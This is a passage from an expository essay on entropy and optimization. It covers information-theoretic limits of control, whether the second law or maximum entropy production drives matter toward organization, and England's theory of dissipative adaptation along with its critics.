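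The defence also works less well for the dealer than for the potter. Nearly every possible order of a deck counts as well shuffled, so the dealer does not bring the deck into a small target set. A dealer who shuffles is therefore an agent with a clear goal, but not an optimizer of the order of the cards. Flint similarly classes the universe, which is heading toward maximum entropy, as at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible configurations already have close to maximum entropy.

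### What a controller must know

Information separates some cases that entropy alone runs together. A freezer needs no knowledge of how the water molecules are arranged, whereas someone who sorts a deck has to look at the cards. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turned this difference into a theorem. Let X be the initial state of a system, C the action that a controller selects and X′ the state that results. Then

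H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy the available actions can produce when the controller does not measure the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the initial state and the selected action. Each bit the controller measures therefore adds at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum. The formula resembles Sagawa and Ueda's limit on work, but its H is the Shannon entropy of whatever variables the controller acts on, so *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) lists the corresponding limit on physical entropy as a separate result.

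Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. The controller cannot reduce the entropy without measuring the bit. If it measures the bit first and flips every 1, the bit always ends up as 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller reduces the entropy by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

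A short proof is in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Consider only the cases in which the controller selects a particular action c. In those cases it does the same as a blind controller that always selects c, applied to a system whose initial states have the distribution p(x|c). No blind controller removes more than ΔH_blind, so

H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind

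Averaging over all actions gives the same inequality for H(X′|C) and H(X|C). An observer who does not know the action is, on average, at least as uncertain as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the two inequalities and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

The basic theorem assumes a finite number of states, a fixed set of actions and a single round of measurement and action. Touchette and Lloyd also derive a version for continuous time. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

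The blind maximum, ΔH_blind, is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller can achieve across all initial distributions, not just the one at hand. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why this matters with a system whose states are strings of five bits. If the controller guesses the string correctly, the string becomes 00000. Otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. In the example, the initial string is one of two, each with probability one half. A controller that measures which one it is will always guess correctly and remove the one bit of entropy. A blind controller will be wrong half the time, and its best result leaves 3.5 bits of entropy. One bit of information has made a difference of 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller that starts with a known string can keep the entropy at zero, so ΔH_blind is zero and not negative.

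This difference grows without limit as the strings get longer. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses a similar rule, in which the action must match the observation, to argue that one bit of observation can allow "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization. This conclusion is compatible with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. A person who learns which of two buttons opens a vault gains one bit, and the vault's contents may be worth any amount.

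The theorem is useful in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they must work. Researchers in this field want to know whether a system that reliably brings about some result must contain a model of its environment. The theorem partly answers this question by showing that if a system removes more entropy than any blind controller could, its actions must carry information about the initial state. An observer can calculate the minimum amount of that information without looking inside the system.

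The inferred minimum can be well below the amount of information a controller actually has. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a correct guess turns the five-bit string into 00000 and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. The blind maximum is 1 bit. A controller that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, so an observer can infer that it has at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually has 4. If the test uses only strings that end in 1, the controller removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the observer can infer that it has at least 3 bits of information.

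Information about the initial state is also much less than a model of how the environment works. A controller that sees all five bits and guesses the opposite of each has the full 5 bits of information but always guesses wrong. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) addresses models more directly, for agents that maximize a reward over many steps. If every possible set of rules for an environment with n states and m actions is initially equally likely, an agent's best policy carries n log₂ m bits of information about the rules. But this result assumes a reward, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's uses only entropy.

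The theorem handles freezing water correctly. The water's entropy falls by 10²³ bits per gram, but a freezer achieves this without measuring the water, so the theorem does not imply that the freezer has information about it. A car's handbrake, one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples of control without measurement, is a similar case. However, the theorem does not identify goals, because it also holds for a controller that forces a system into an unwanted state. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control and add that control requires more.

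### Three ways to lower a subsystem's entropy

Total entropy cannot fall, so an optimizer that lowers the entropy of one subsystem has to make up for it elsewhere. Daniel C distinguishes three ways to do this. For a sorted deck, the ideal changes in bits are as follows.

| Method | Deck | Agent's memory | Mutual information between deck and memory | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release waste heat | −226 | 0 | 0 | +226 |
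| Record the old order in memory | −226 | +226 | 0 | 0 |
| Use a record that already exists | −226 | 0 | −226 | 0 |

Maxwell's demon records the old arrangement of the molecules in its memory, but an agent could instead start with a record, such as a list of the order of the cards in a shuffled deck. The list and the deck each have 226 bits of entropy, but together they have only 226, because either can be worked out from the other. If the agent uses the list to sort the deck, the deck ends up with no entropy, while the list still has 226 bits but no longer matches the deck. The total is unchanged, so in principle the sorting need not produce any heat. Yudkowsky's essay on the second law makes the same argument about a glass of hot water. Someone who knew the position and velocity of every molecule could extract work from the water and leave ice behind.

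Recording the old order and using an existing record are more similar than the table suggests. Daniel C notes that a demon can copy the molecules' positions and then act on the copy, which splits the recording method into a measurement followed by the use of a record. Like a freezer, a human card sorter mostly uses waste heat, because the brain soon loses track of the old order. The three methods describe where the entropy can go, and any process that makes part of the world more orderly has to use at least one of them, whether or not it has a goal.

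### Can Kolmogorov complexity remove the observer?

Shannon entropy depends on a probability distribution, which may differ between observers. A magician who has memorised the order of a deck assigns it zero bits of entropy, while the audience assigns it 226. Daniel C finds this unsatisfactory for a quantity that is supposed to measure a system's capacity to do work. He argues that the space left in a demon's memory cannot depend on what a bystander believes about the contents.

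He proposes replacing Shannon entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. One divides a system's states into cells and labels each cell with a string of bits. When all cells are the same size, the entropy of a state is the complexity of its cell's label. This algorithmic entropy is defined for a single state, so it doesn't require a probability distribution. A deck in factory order has low entropy because a short program can print it, while most shuffled decks have high entropy. If the demon's memory holds a billion binary digits of π, the demon can replace them with a short program and reuse the space, even if the digits look random to everyone else.

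The proposal explains well why the magician can do things with the shuffled deck that the audience cannot. The deck has about 226 bits of algorithmic entropy, but close to zero given the contents of the magician's brain. Both values are the same for every observer, because the proposal treats the magician's beliefs as a physical record.

Someone still has to pick the cells, and the deck's algorithmic entropy can be 49 bits or 226, depending on whether the labels describe colours or individual cards. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it. For any two general-purpose computers, the difference is at most the length of a program that makes one simulate the other. Daniel C relies on an argument by Aram Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter that this difference is small for realistic computers. That is convincing for a glass of water, because a thousand bits would be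 negligible next to its entropy of around 10²⁵ bits or more. But a thousand bits would be more than four times even the larger figure for the deck.

There is also no general procedure for calculating Kolmogorov complexity. A compression program can show that a string has a short description but cannot prove that no shorter one exists. For example, a memory full of encrypted zeros has low algorithmic entropy, since a short program and the key will reproduce it. But a demon without the key could not find that program in any reasonable time, so for that demon the memory is effectively full. What a demon can do with its memory therefore still depends on what it knows.

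Algorithmic entropy, as a measure of optimization, also misses a case that Shannon entropy catches. Suppose someone rearranges every deck into the same randomly chosen order. All starting orders lead to the same result, so the person is clearly an optimizer, and the Shannon entropy falls by 226 bits. The algorithmic entropy of a typical deck hardly changes, because the target order takes as long to describe as the order it replaced. *Proof Explained* lists versions of Touchette and Lloyd's theorem for Kolmogorov complexity and for expected utility as open problems. The expected utility version would show how much an agent has to know to get what it prefers.

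## Does the second law drive matter toward organization?

The second law alone does not show that matter tends to become organized. It requires only that an optimizer that reduces entropy in one part of the world increase it elsewhere by at least as much. Some writers on evolution go further, arguing that matter becomes organized because organized systems produce entropy faster than disorganized ones, and that hurricanes, organisms and minds all result from this tendency. But the second law does not specify how fast entropy must increase, so petrol obeys it whether it is sitting in a sealed can or burning.

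Two other statements do concern how fast entropy is produced. Ilya Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production applies close to equilibrium, where differences in temperature, pressure or voltage are small. According to the theorem, a system under fixed outside conditions settles into the steady state that produces entropy as slowly as those conditions allow. The maximum entropy production principle, which applies far from equilibrium, states that a system with many possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. Prigogine proved his theorem under strict conditions, but the maximum principle, on which the argument about organisms and minds depends, is a hypothesis.

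### Minimum production near equilibrium

Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, trace the idea of a minimum back to Gustav Kirchhoff's work on electrical circuits in 1848. Suppose a 3-volt battery drives current through a 1-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor in a row. If the voltage across the first resistor is v, the two together give off

v² + (3 − v)²/2

watts of heat. The smallest possible value is 3 watts, at v = 1, where both resistors carry 1 ampere. At v = 1.5 the heat would be 3.4 watts, but the first resistor would carry more current than the second. Charge would then build up between them until v fell to 1. Dividing the heat by the temperature gives the entropy production, so the steady state is the one that produces entropy most slowly.

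The same circuit also obeys a maximum principle. If both resistors carry the same current I, and all the battery's power, 3I watts, turns into heat, 3I² watts, then I can only be 0 or 1 ampere. The real current is 1 ampere, the value that produces more heat. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) points out that such results only seem to contradict each other. The earlier calculation compares the real state with states in which charge accumulates, while this one compares it with states in which energy and charge already balance.

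Prigogine's theorem requires each flow to be proportional to the force that drives it, with a constant coefficient. Even ordinary heat conduction satisfies this only approximately. A uniform metal rod with its ends at 400 and 200 kelvin has a temperature of 300 kelvin in the middle. The temperature profile with the least entropy production would be 283 kelvin there and produce about 4% less entropy. If the ends are at 300 and 290 kelvin, the two profiles differ by only 0.04 kelvin in the middle. Rupe and Crutchfield use this example to argue that steady states generally coincide with an extremum of entropy production only at equilibrium.

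Prigogine later tried to extend the approach to what he called dissipative structures, patterns that a flow of energy sustains, such as Bénard cells. Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox found counterexamples to his stability criterion. Prigogine and Dilip Kondepudi concede in their textbook that far from equilibrium "there is no such general principle for determining the state of the system".

### Paltridge's climate in two boxes

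The best-known evidence for the maximum principle comes from climate science. In 1975 Garth Paltridge modeled the Earth as ten boxes from pole to pole. The energy balance of each box did not determine how much heat the air and oceans carry between latitudes. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics* (2021) recounts that he obtained realistic values by choosing the state with an extreme value of entropy exchange, which later writers interpreted as maximum entropy production.

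Two boxes are enough to show how this works. The warm box absorbs sunlight Qh, the cold box absorbs Qc, and heat F flows from warm to cold, all in watts per square metre. Each box radiates A + BT, a straight-line approximation to the true law of thermal radiation. In a steady state,

Qh − F = A + B·Th and Qc + F = A + B·Tc

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the temperature difference:

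Th − Tc = (Qh − Qc − 2F)/B

The heat flow takes entropy F/Th from the warm box and adds F/Tc to the cold one. If T is the average temperature, entropy production is therefore about

F(Th − Tc)/T² = F(Qh − Qc − 2F)/(B·T²)

This is zero when no heat flows and when enough flows to make the temperatures equal. It peaks near F = (Qh − Qc)/4. Lorenz (2025), in *The Lucky Engine*, uses 300 and 170 watts per square metre for the absorbed sunlight, a difference of 130. With B = 2.09 watts per square metre per kelvin, the results are as follows.

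| Heat transport F (W/m²) | Temperature difference (K) | Entropy production, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 0% |
| 16 | 47 | 75% |
| 32.5 | 31 | 100% |
| 49 | 16 | 75% |
| 65 | 0 | 0% |

At the peak, heat transport halves the 62-kelvin difference. Lorenz notes that the Earth lies close to this state.

Saturn's moon Titan is a stronger test. Its air is denser than the Earth's and it rotates slowly, so heat should pass easily from its equator to its poles. Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2000), in *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, point out that the temperature difference between them would then be about 0.01 kelvin, but Voyager 1 found about 3 kelvin. The principle of maximum entropy production gives roughly the right value for Titan, and also for Mars.

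Critics objected that the calculation ignores how fast a planet rotates, which strongly affects its winds. Jupp and Cox, in *MEP and planetary climates* (2010), added wind, friction and rotation to the two boxes. For Earth, Mars and Titan, they found the same maximum as before, because these atmospheres can carry enough heat to reach it. However, they set surface friction to whatever value maximizes entropy production, so their model shows that the planets can reach the maximum but doesn't explain why they should.

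The climate evidence has other weaknesses. In the straight-line model, maximizing entropy production halves the temperature difference whatever the value of B, so it gives a fairly good answer for any planet with moderate heat transport. *Extremal principle of entropy production in the climate system* also obtains plausible climates by minimizing the part of entropy production that comes from radiation. A 2007 attempt to use the maximization principle in a global climate model predicted an implausible loss of cloud when carbon dioxide doubled.

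Lorenz offers an explanation that needs no special law. Heat flow drives winds and friction slows them, so a steady state occurs where the two balance. With a single wind pattern, that balance could lie anywhere, but with many patterns at once, far more combinations balance near the maximum than far from it, so the climate will probably be near the maximum too. This assumes that the climate moves fairly evenly among the possible combinations. Lorenz stresses that on this account the system makes no "choice", although earlier papers often used that word.

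### Dewar's derivation from path entropy

Roderick Dewar tried to derive the maximum principle from statistics. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003), considers microscopic paths, meaning complete histories of every particle over a time τ. He assigns probabilities to the paths by maximizing their Shannon entropy subject to what an observer knows about the system. This path entropy measures an observer's ignorance of molecular histories, unlike the entropy over an agent's future paths in theories of goal-directed behaviour. Apart from effects at the start and end of a path, the result is

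p(path) ∝ exp(τσ/2k)

where σ is the path's average rate of entropy production. Running the path backwards changes the sign of σ, so a path is exp(τσ/k) times as probable as its reverse. If it produces 10k of entropy, it is about 22,000 times as probable. This relation, the fluctuation theorem, has support from simulations and experiments. But it compares a process with its own reverse, and the maximum principle requires a comparison between fast processes and slow ones.

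Dewar makes that comparison in a second step. Energy balance still allows many steady states, and he selects the one with the largest path entropy, which is approximately the logarithm of the number of paths that produce the average amount of entropy. He assumes, without proof, that this number grows with entropy production. Under that assumption, the selected state is the one with maximum entropy production.

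In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) tested the assumption on a simple model in which a fixed quantity moves forward or backward between two sites at every step. Without a driving force, both directions are equally likely, and each step has one bit of entropy. If a force makes nine steps in ten go forward, the model produces more entropy, but the entropy of each step falls to 0.47 bits. Over 100 steps, the number of typical paths falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁴⁷. Dewar's argument therefore leads to minimum entropy production near equilibrium in this model.

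In 2005 Dewar published another derivation, which approximates the fluctuations of a flow by a bell curve around its average. Bruers objects that the curve must also be accurate for the reversed flow, which is possible only if the average flow is close to zero, so the proof covers only systems near equilibrium. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker raised a related objection in 2007. According to *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010), they argued that Dewar had used two approximations outside their valid range, one of them in linking the fluctuation theorem to the maximum principle.

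Even a valid proof might not have helped Paltridge because, as Bruers points out, he maximized the entropy production of one unknown heat flow, not the total. In a chain of two links where only the first link's conductance is known, maximizing entropy production in the second link gives it the same conductance as the first, while maximizing the total makes the second link conduct perfectly.

In 2009 Dewar presented the principle as an "inference algorithm" that turns physical assumptions into predictions. A wrong prediction then shows that the assumptions left out a constraint, as he had suggested in 2003. This is a reasonable way to make forecasts from incomplete knowledge. But on this reading the principle no longer describes a tendency of matter, so it cannot explain why organisms exist.

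### Which entropy, and under which constraints?

Bénard cells are the standard example of order that speeds up entropy production. When the plates above and below a liquid have fixed temperatures, convection carries more heat than conduction, so entropy production rises. If the heater supplies a fixed power instead, convection lowers entropy production. Suppose 100 watts pass through the liquid to a top plate at 300 kelvin, and convection cools the bottom plate from 310 to 305 kelvin. Entropy production in the liquid falls by about half, although the same kind of pattern has appeared.

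In *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states* (2007), Bruers also constructed a chemical counterexample to the claim that the most stable steady state produces the most entropy. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) presents another counterexample, based on an equation that describes waves and patterns.

A recent experiment supports one version of the maximum entropy production principle, but only if the boundary is drawn around the whole circuit. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, applied a voltage to silver particles in alcohol, with a resistor in series. The particles formed a conducting chain, and the current rose. In 21 runs with silver flakes, the final current averaged 97% of the highest value the resistor allowed. With 70 volts and 500 kilohms, the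 whole circuit can give off at most 9.8 milliwatts of heat. Heating in the sample peaks at 2.5 milliwatts, when its resistance equals the resistor's. As the chain's resistance falls further, the circuit approaches its maximum while heating in the sample drops to around 0.1 milliwatts, so the organized part of the circuit ends up producing very little of the entropy.

When Han and colleagues connected two samples in parallel, usually only one formed a chain, because that chain lowered the voltage across the other sample. They regard this as a physical form of natural selection. It is a clear case of competition for a limited supply, but Ohm's law implies that any drop in resistance raises the circuit's total heating. A plain metal rod between the electrodes would come closer to the maximum heating than the chain did. Some silver nanowire samples never formed a chain, even under nominally the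 same conditions.

Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, call the principle essential for a consistent understanding of how life began and evolved. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that physicists do not generally accept it, and Lorenz writes that it "has yet to find a secure footing".

### From faster flows to organisms and minds

Rod Swenson made the best-known argument linking fast entropy production to life and mind. His law of maximum entropy production states that a system will take the available paths that use up a difference in energy fastest, given the constraints. Ordered flow can do this faster than disordered flow, as in a Bénard cell, so he concluded that the world should produce order whenever it can. Perception fits this account because an animal that detects distant food can use energy that a process without perception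 would leave unused. England's later theory of dissipative adaptation instead concerns the energy that matter has absorbed while reaching its present form.

In *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1994), Eric Schneider and James Kay argued that systems resist being pushed away from equilibrium by every available means, and that life is one of those means. As evidence, they cited aircraft measurements showing that mature forests had cooler surfaces than cleared land. A given amount of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature, so a cooler forest produces more entropy from the sunlight it absorbs.

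The difference is small, however. Suppose a forest at 300 kelvin absorbs 900 watts of sunlight per square metre. The sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin, so entropy production is roughly

900 × (1/300 − 1/5,800) ≈ 2.8

joules per kelvin each second. A black asphalt car park at 320 kelvin that absorbs 950 watts also produces about 2.8. It is hotter, but it reflects less light. Absorbing sunlight accounts for nearly all the entropy production in both cases, and it does not require any organization.

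A wildfire produces entropy much faster than either. If it burns two kilograms of wood and needles per square metre in a minute, it releases about 600 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Surroundings at 300 kelvin then gain about 2,000 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, roughly 700 times what the living forest produces in full sun. The fire also destroys most of the organization that Schneider and Kay wanted to explain. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* gives a similar example, in which a spark turns the slow reaction of methane and oxygen into hot combustion.

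A long-term comparison does not clearly favour the forest over the fire. The forest lasts for centuries and the fire only for a minute, and about twelve hours of full sun are enough for the forest to match the fire's total, but the charred ground also absorbs sunlight after the fire has gone out. Swenson's law in any case concerns the fastest path at each moment. A defender could add that no spark was available, which is often true, but then the missing spark explains why the forest is still standing.

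Natural selection does not favour dissipation in itself. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* argues that selection favours useful energy capture, meaning that an organism uses the energy it gains to obtain more. An animal that wasted its food as heat would produce more entropy than its neighbours but probably leave fewer offspring. A hibernating bear survives the winter by sharply cutting its entropy production.

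Goal-directed behaviour can likewise raise or lower the rate of entropy production. People raise it when they light a stove and lower it when they insulate a house. Firefighters have to locate a wildfire, plan and cooperate to put it out, and doing so reduces entropy production by a factor of hundreds. A high rate of entropy production is therefore a poor criterion for agency, because the fire meets it better than the firefighters do.

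## Does driven matter adapt to its energy source?

The physicist Jeremy England proposed a theory called dissipative adaptation, which differs from maximum entropy production by linking a system's organization to how much energy it absorbed and released on the way to its present state, not how fast it releases energy now. Physicists call an outside force that keeps doing work on a system a drive. If a drive has a regular pattern, such as light of one colour or steady shaking, England expects the matter it acts on to settle into arrangements that look fitted to that pattern. The theory grew out of his earlier work on the least heat a living thing must release when it copies itself.

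### The heat cost of a copy

England's starting point is the fluctuation relation, another name for the fluctuation theorem in Dewar's work. In terms of heat released to a bath at temperature T, it reads

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the system releases along the path.

Nobody can follow the microscopic path of a dividing bacterium, so England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, groups microstates into macrostates. He imagines a microbiologist who looks at every possible microstate of a flask and counts the live bacteria in each. Macrostate I contains one bacterium and its food, and macrostate II contains two bacteria and their waste. England accepts that self-replication exists only relative to such a classification. He writes that if we look only at the motions of the particles, we can find no more agency in a bacterium's atoms than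 in those of the sugar it eats.

Averaging the fluctuation relation over all paths from I to II gives

P(II→I) / P(I→II) = ⟨exp(−Q/kT − s)⟩

where s is the change in the system's own entropy along a path, in units of k. As with the Jarzynski equality, a limit on the averages follows:

⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)]

where ΔS is the average of s. If a replicator copies itself at rate g and turns back into its ingredients at rate δ, the ratio on the right is g/δ. The heat released per copy is therefore at least kT × [ln(g/δ) − ΔS]. A replicator that copies itself 100,000 times as often as it reverts has to release at least 11.5 kT, less the internal entropy change. That is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin, or a little over half of what a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. If copying turns scattered ingredients into an ordered body, ΔS is negative and the minimum is higher.

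England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that copies itself in the laboratory. Its population doubles in about an hour, and the molecule takes about four years to fall apart. The ratio of these times is 35,000, so the minimum heat released per copy is 10.5 kT. The copying reaction releases around 16 kT. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 26 kT, so DNA could not copy itself as fast using the same reaction. England connects this to the hypothesis that the first replicating molecules were RNA.

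England needed the probability that a cell of the bacterium *E. coli* turns back into food. He instead used the probability of an event he considered more likely, that water breaks all 1.6 billion peptide bonds in the cell's proteins during one 20-minute division. He concluded that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat. The published version, England (2013), *Statistical physics of self-replication*, gave a weaker estimate, which MIT News reported as at most about six times the minimum.

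Even a factor of six may be too low. A peptide bond lasts about 600 years, so its chance of breaking within 20 minutes is about 1 in 16 million. If the bonds break independently, the probability that they all break in that time is about exp(−2.7 × 10¹⁰). Kolchinsky (2024) reports in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that the published paper instead gives exp(−6.7 × 10¹⁰). A dividing *E. coli* produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k of entropy, which would be about twelve times the minimum if the exponent is −2.7 × 10¹⁰.

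### Death is not the reverse of birth

Kolchinsky has a more serious objection. In England's derivation, δ is the rate at which a replicator turns back into the exact ingredients it came from, but real replicators decay into something else. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. With this death rate as δ, the bound requires only 7.6 k of entropy per division, and the actual amount is more than 40 billion times larger. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, had also argued that death cannot stand in for "de-birth", even as a rough estimate.

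The RNA example has the same weakness. England used the rate at which water breaks the molecule, but the reverse of copying is a different reaction, which consumes pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying. With enough pyrophosphate, that reaction can remove a building block in about a minute. The true minimum for this molecule could therefore be well below 10.5 kT.

Kolchinsky also proves that a replicator cannot revert to its ingredients at a fixed rate per individual, contrary to an assumption in England's formula. Suppose that, 1,000 times a second, a molecule X helps an ingredient A turn into another X, and that the exact reverse, in which one X helps another turn back into A, happens once every 100 seconds. The forward rate is 100,000 times the reverse rate, and thermodynamics requires the same ratio for every other route between A and X under the same conditions. If X also fell apart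 into A unaided once a second, A would have to turn into X unaided 100,000 times a second. Nearly all new X molecules would then form without help from existing ones, so X would not be a replicator.

England's inequality still holds for true reversals, but it does not set a general minimum on how much a replicator must dissipate to grow fast and live long. It also gives no reason to expect replicators to appear in the first place, which is closer to what dissipative adaptation is supposed to explain.

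### How a drive could shape matter

In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) ask which of two possible outcomes a driven system is more likely to reach. Let the system start in state i and end in either j or k. Applying the fluctuation relation to each outcome and dividing gives

P(i→j) / P(i→k) = [P*(j→i) / P*(k→i)] × [⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩ for i→k / ⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩ for i→j]

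P* is the probability of returning to i when the drive runs backwards. For macrostates, a further factor favours the one with more microstates. If a return to i is equally likely from j and k, and the path to j always releases 5 kT more heat, the system is about 150 times as likely to end up in j as in k.

Without a drive, a system can release heat only by losing its own energy, so this factor favours low-energy states, as at equilibrium. A driven system can also absorb work and release it as heat. In 2015, England restated the relation in terms of absorbed work and introduced the term "dissipative adaptation".

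The heat released must also be consistent across paths. If every path to j releases 5 kT, the average of exp(−Q/kT) is 0.0067. If half the paths release nothing and half release 10 kT, the average heat is the same, but the average of exp(−Q/kT) is 0.5. With equal chances of return, the outcome with variable heat is about 74 times less likely than the one with constant heat. Perunov and colleagues therefore do not predict that matter will simply maximize dissipation. They also point out that a driven system can produce heat by cycling through the same states, which brings it no closer to a new one.

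In one example, a particle can hop from a middle state to the left or the right. At first all three states have the same energy, and both barriers between them are 10 kT high. The drive then raises and lowers the left state and the left barrier together, by up to 5 kT each way. Because they move together, the barrier for returning from the left stays at 10 kT. The barrier for hopping left from the middle falls to 5 kT at its lowest, when a hop left is about 150 times as likely as a hop right. Averaged over a full cycle of the drive, it is 27 times as likely. A hop left when the barrier is lowest also releases 5 kT of heat, because the left state is then 5 kT below the middle one. The drive later does work to raise the particle again.

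A large collection of atoms can change its arrangement in about 10²⁵ independent directions, and Perunov and colleagues argue that changes in a few of these directions will resemble the leftward hop. They expect these changes often to involve resonance. A child on a swing absorbs far more energy from pushes that match the swing's rhythm, and an arrangement of atoms likewise absorbs most from a drive at one of its natural frequencies. That energy lets the atoms cross barriers that thermal motion alone would rarely overcome. Once they release it as heat, they can't easily go back. The final arrangement may then look fitted to the drive, although nothing has reproduced or undergone natural selection.

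### The comparison with other routes

The step from the fluctuation relation to this prediction has the same gap that Dewar faced, because the relation compares a path only with its own reverse, not with other paths from the same starting point. Suppose one reaction releases 20 kT but has such a high barrier that it happens once a year, while another releases 2 kT and happens every second. The first is almost 500 million times as likely as its reverse and the second only about seven times, yet the system will nearly always take the second. The factor P* in the equation accounts for this, because the first reaction's reverse is much rarer than the second's.

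Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, credits this objection to an anonymous referee, who wrote that absorbing work need not make a path "kinetically favored over completely different routes". Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, write instead that England's bound implies systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation. This follows only if the chances of return are equal, and Perunov and colleagues designed the hopping example so that they are. They acknowledge that finding these chances in a real system would take as much knowledge as simulating the system in full.

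Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes made a related criticism in 2018. They studied models of molecular motors, daily biological clocks and sensory adaptation, and found conditions in which more dissipation made each work less well. Performance also depends on how often a system makes transitions in either direction, which entropy production does not measure. This is a stronger objection to the popular version of England's theory, in which matter evolves to dissipate as much as possible, than to his equation, which already includes chances of return and a penalty for irregular heat. But if kinetics can outweigh dissipation, one cannot use dissipation alone to predict where a system will end up, and the theory needs tests on particular systems.

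### Energy-seeking and energy-avoiding states

Simulations and experiments have found some states of driven matter that keep absorbing energy from the drive and others that absorb unusually little. Physicists call these energy-seeking and energy-avoiding, although the terms don't imply that the matter wants anything.

In a 2017 paper, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that could form and break bonds while a periodic force shook them. The particles tended to form structures that resonated at the frequency of the force and so absorbed more energy from it. However, some results showed the opposite. Marsh quotes the paper's finding that in one case the final states were "less capable of absorbing work than their predecessors", even though absorbed work had helped to produce them.

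In the same year, Jordan Horowitz and England simulated chemical mixtures with randomly chosen reactions. The environment could drive a reaction strongly only at certain rare combinations of concentrations. Over long times, the mixtures settled in states of extreme forcing more often than expected by chance. This energy-seeking result is notable because the strongly driven states were hard to find.

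In 2019, Hridesh Kedia and colleagues, including England, simulated networks of springs under a periodic force. Each spring had two stable lengths, so a network had an enormous number of stable shapes. The springs kept switching between lengths until the network reached a shape that absorbed little work from that particular force. Such a shape would plausibly last, because a network that absorbs little energy has little with which to change again.

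There is less evidence from laboratory experiments. Perunov and colleagues cite one in which silver nanorods assembled under light of different colours and came to resonate with the colour used, which would be energy-seeking. In 2018 Esra te Brinke and colleagues put FtsZ, a protein that helps bacteria divide, into droplets with the fuel molecule GTP. The protein formed fibrils that grew, stretched the droplets and split in two. The fibrils continually use fuel, so they are closer to energy-seeking than to energy-avoiding. Te Brinke and colleagues explained the growth and division by reaction rates, diffusion and surface forces. The experiment did not test whether fibrils that had dissipated more energy were more likely to form than other structures, although the paper's title includes "dissipative adaptation".

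The quantum versions are calculations for systems with only a few energy levels. In *Quantum dissipative adaptation*, Valente, Brito and Werlang (2021) considered an atom-like system with two low-energy states, a and b, and one excited state. A single-photon pulse of light can excite the system from a but not from b, and the excited system can then fall into either state. The probability of moving from a to b is proportional to the work absorbed from the pulse, as dissipative adaptation suggests. The outcome also depends heavily on kinetics, since the system stays in b only because the light cannot excite it from there. Physicists have long used the same effect, called optical pumping, to prepare atoms in a chosen state.

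Werlang, Matos and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems*, replaced the single photon with a steady beam. The same system again ends up in b and, at zero temperature, stops absorbing light. A system with one low state and two excited states instead keeps absorbing energy indefinitely, and at one beam strength in their calculations it spends a third of its time excited. A four-level system can do either, depending on which transition the light drives. They conclude that the steady rate of dissipation cannot be the general principle, because systems under the same light and at the same temperature can behave in opposite ways. They hypothesize that the principle may instead be the total heat released on the way to the final state.

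A recent simulation shows that one structure can dissipate more energy than another without being more or less likely to form. In *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation*, Du, Cao and Hou (2026) modelled self-propelled colloids, which are microscopic particles suspended in a liquid, with hard cores and soft shells. In 100 runs from random starting positions, the particles formed stripes 51 times and groups of three 49 times. This split is consistent with equal odds, even though the stripes dissipate more energy.

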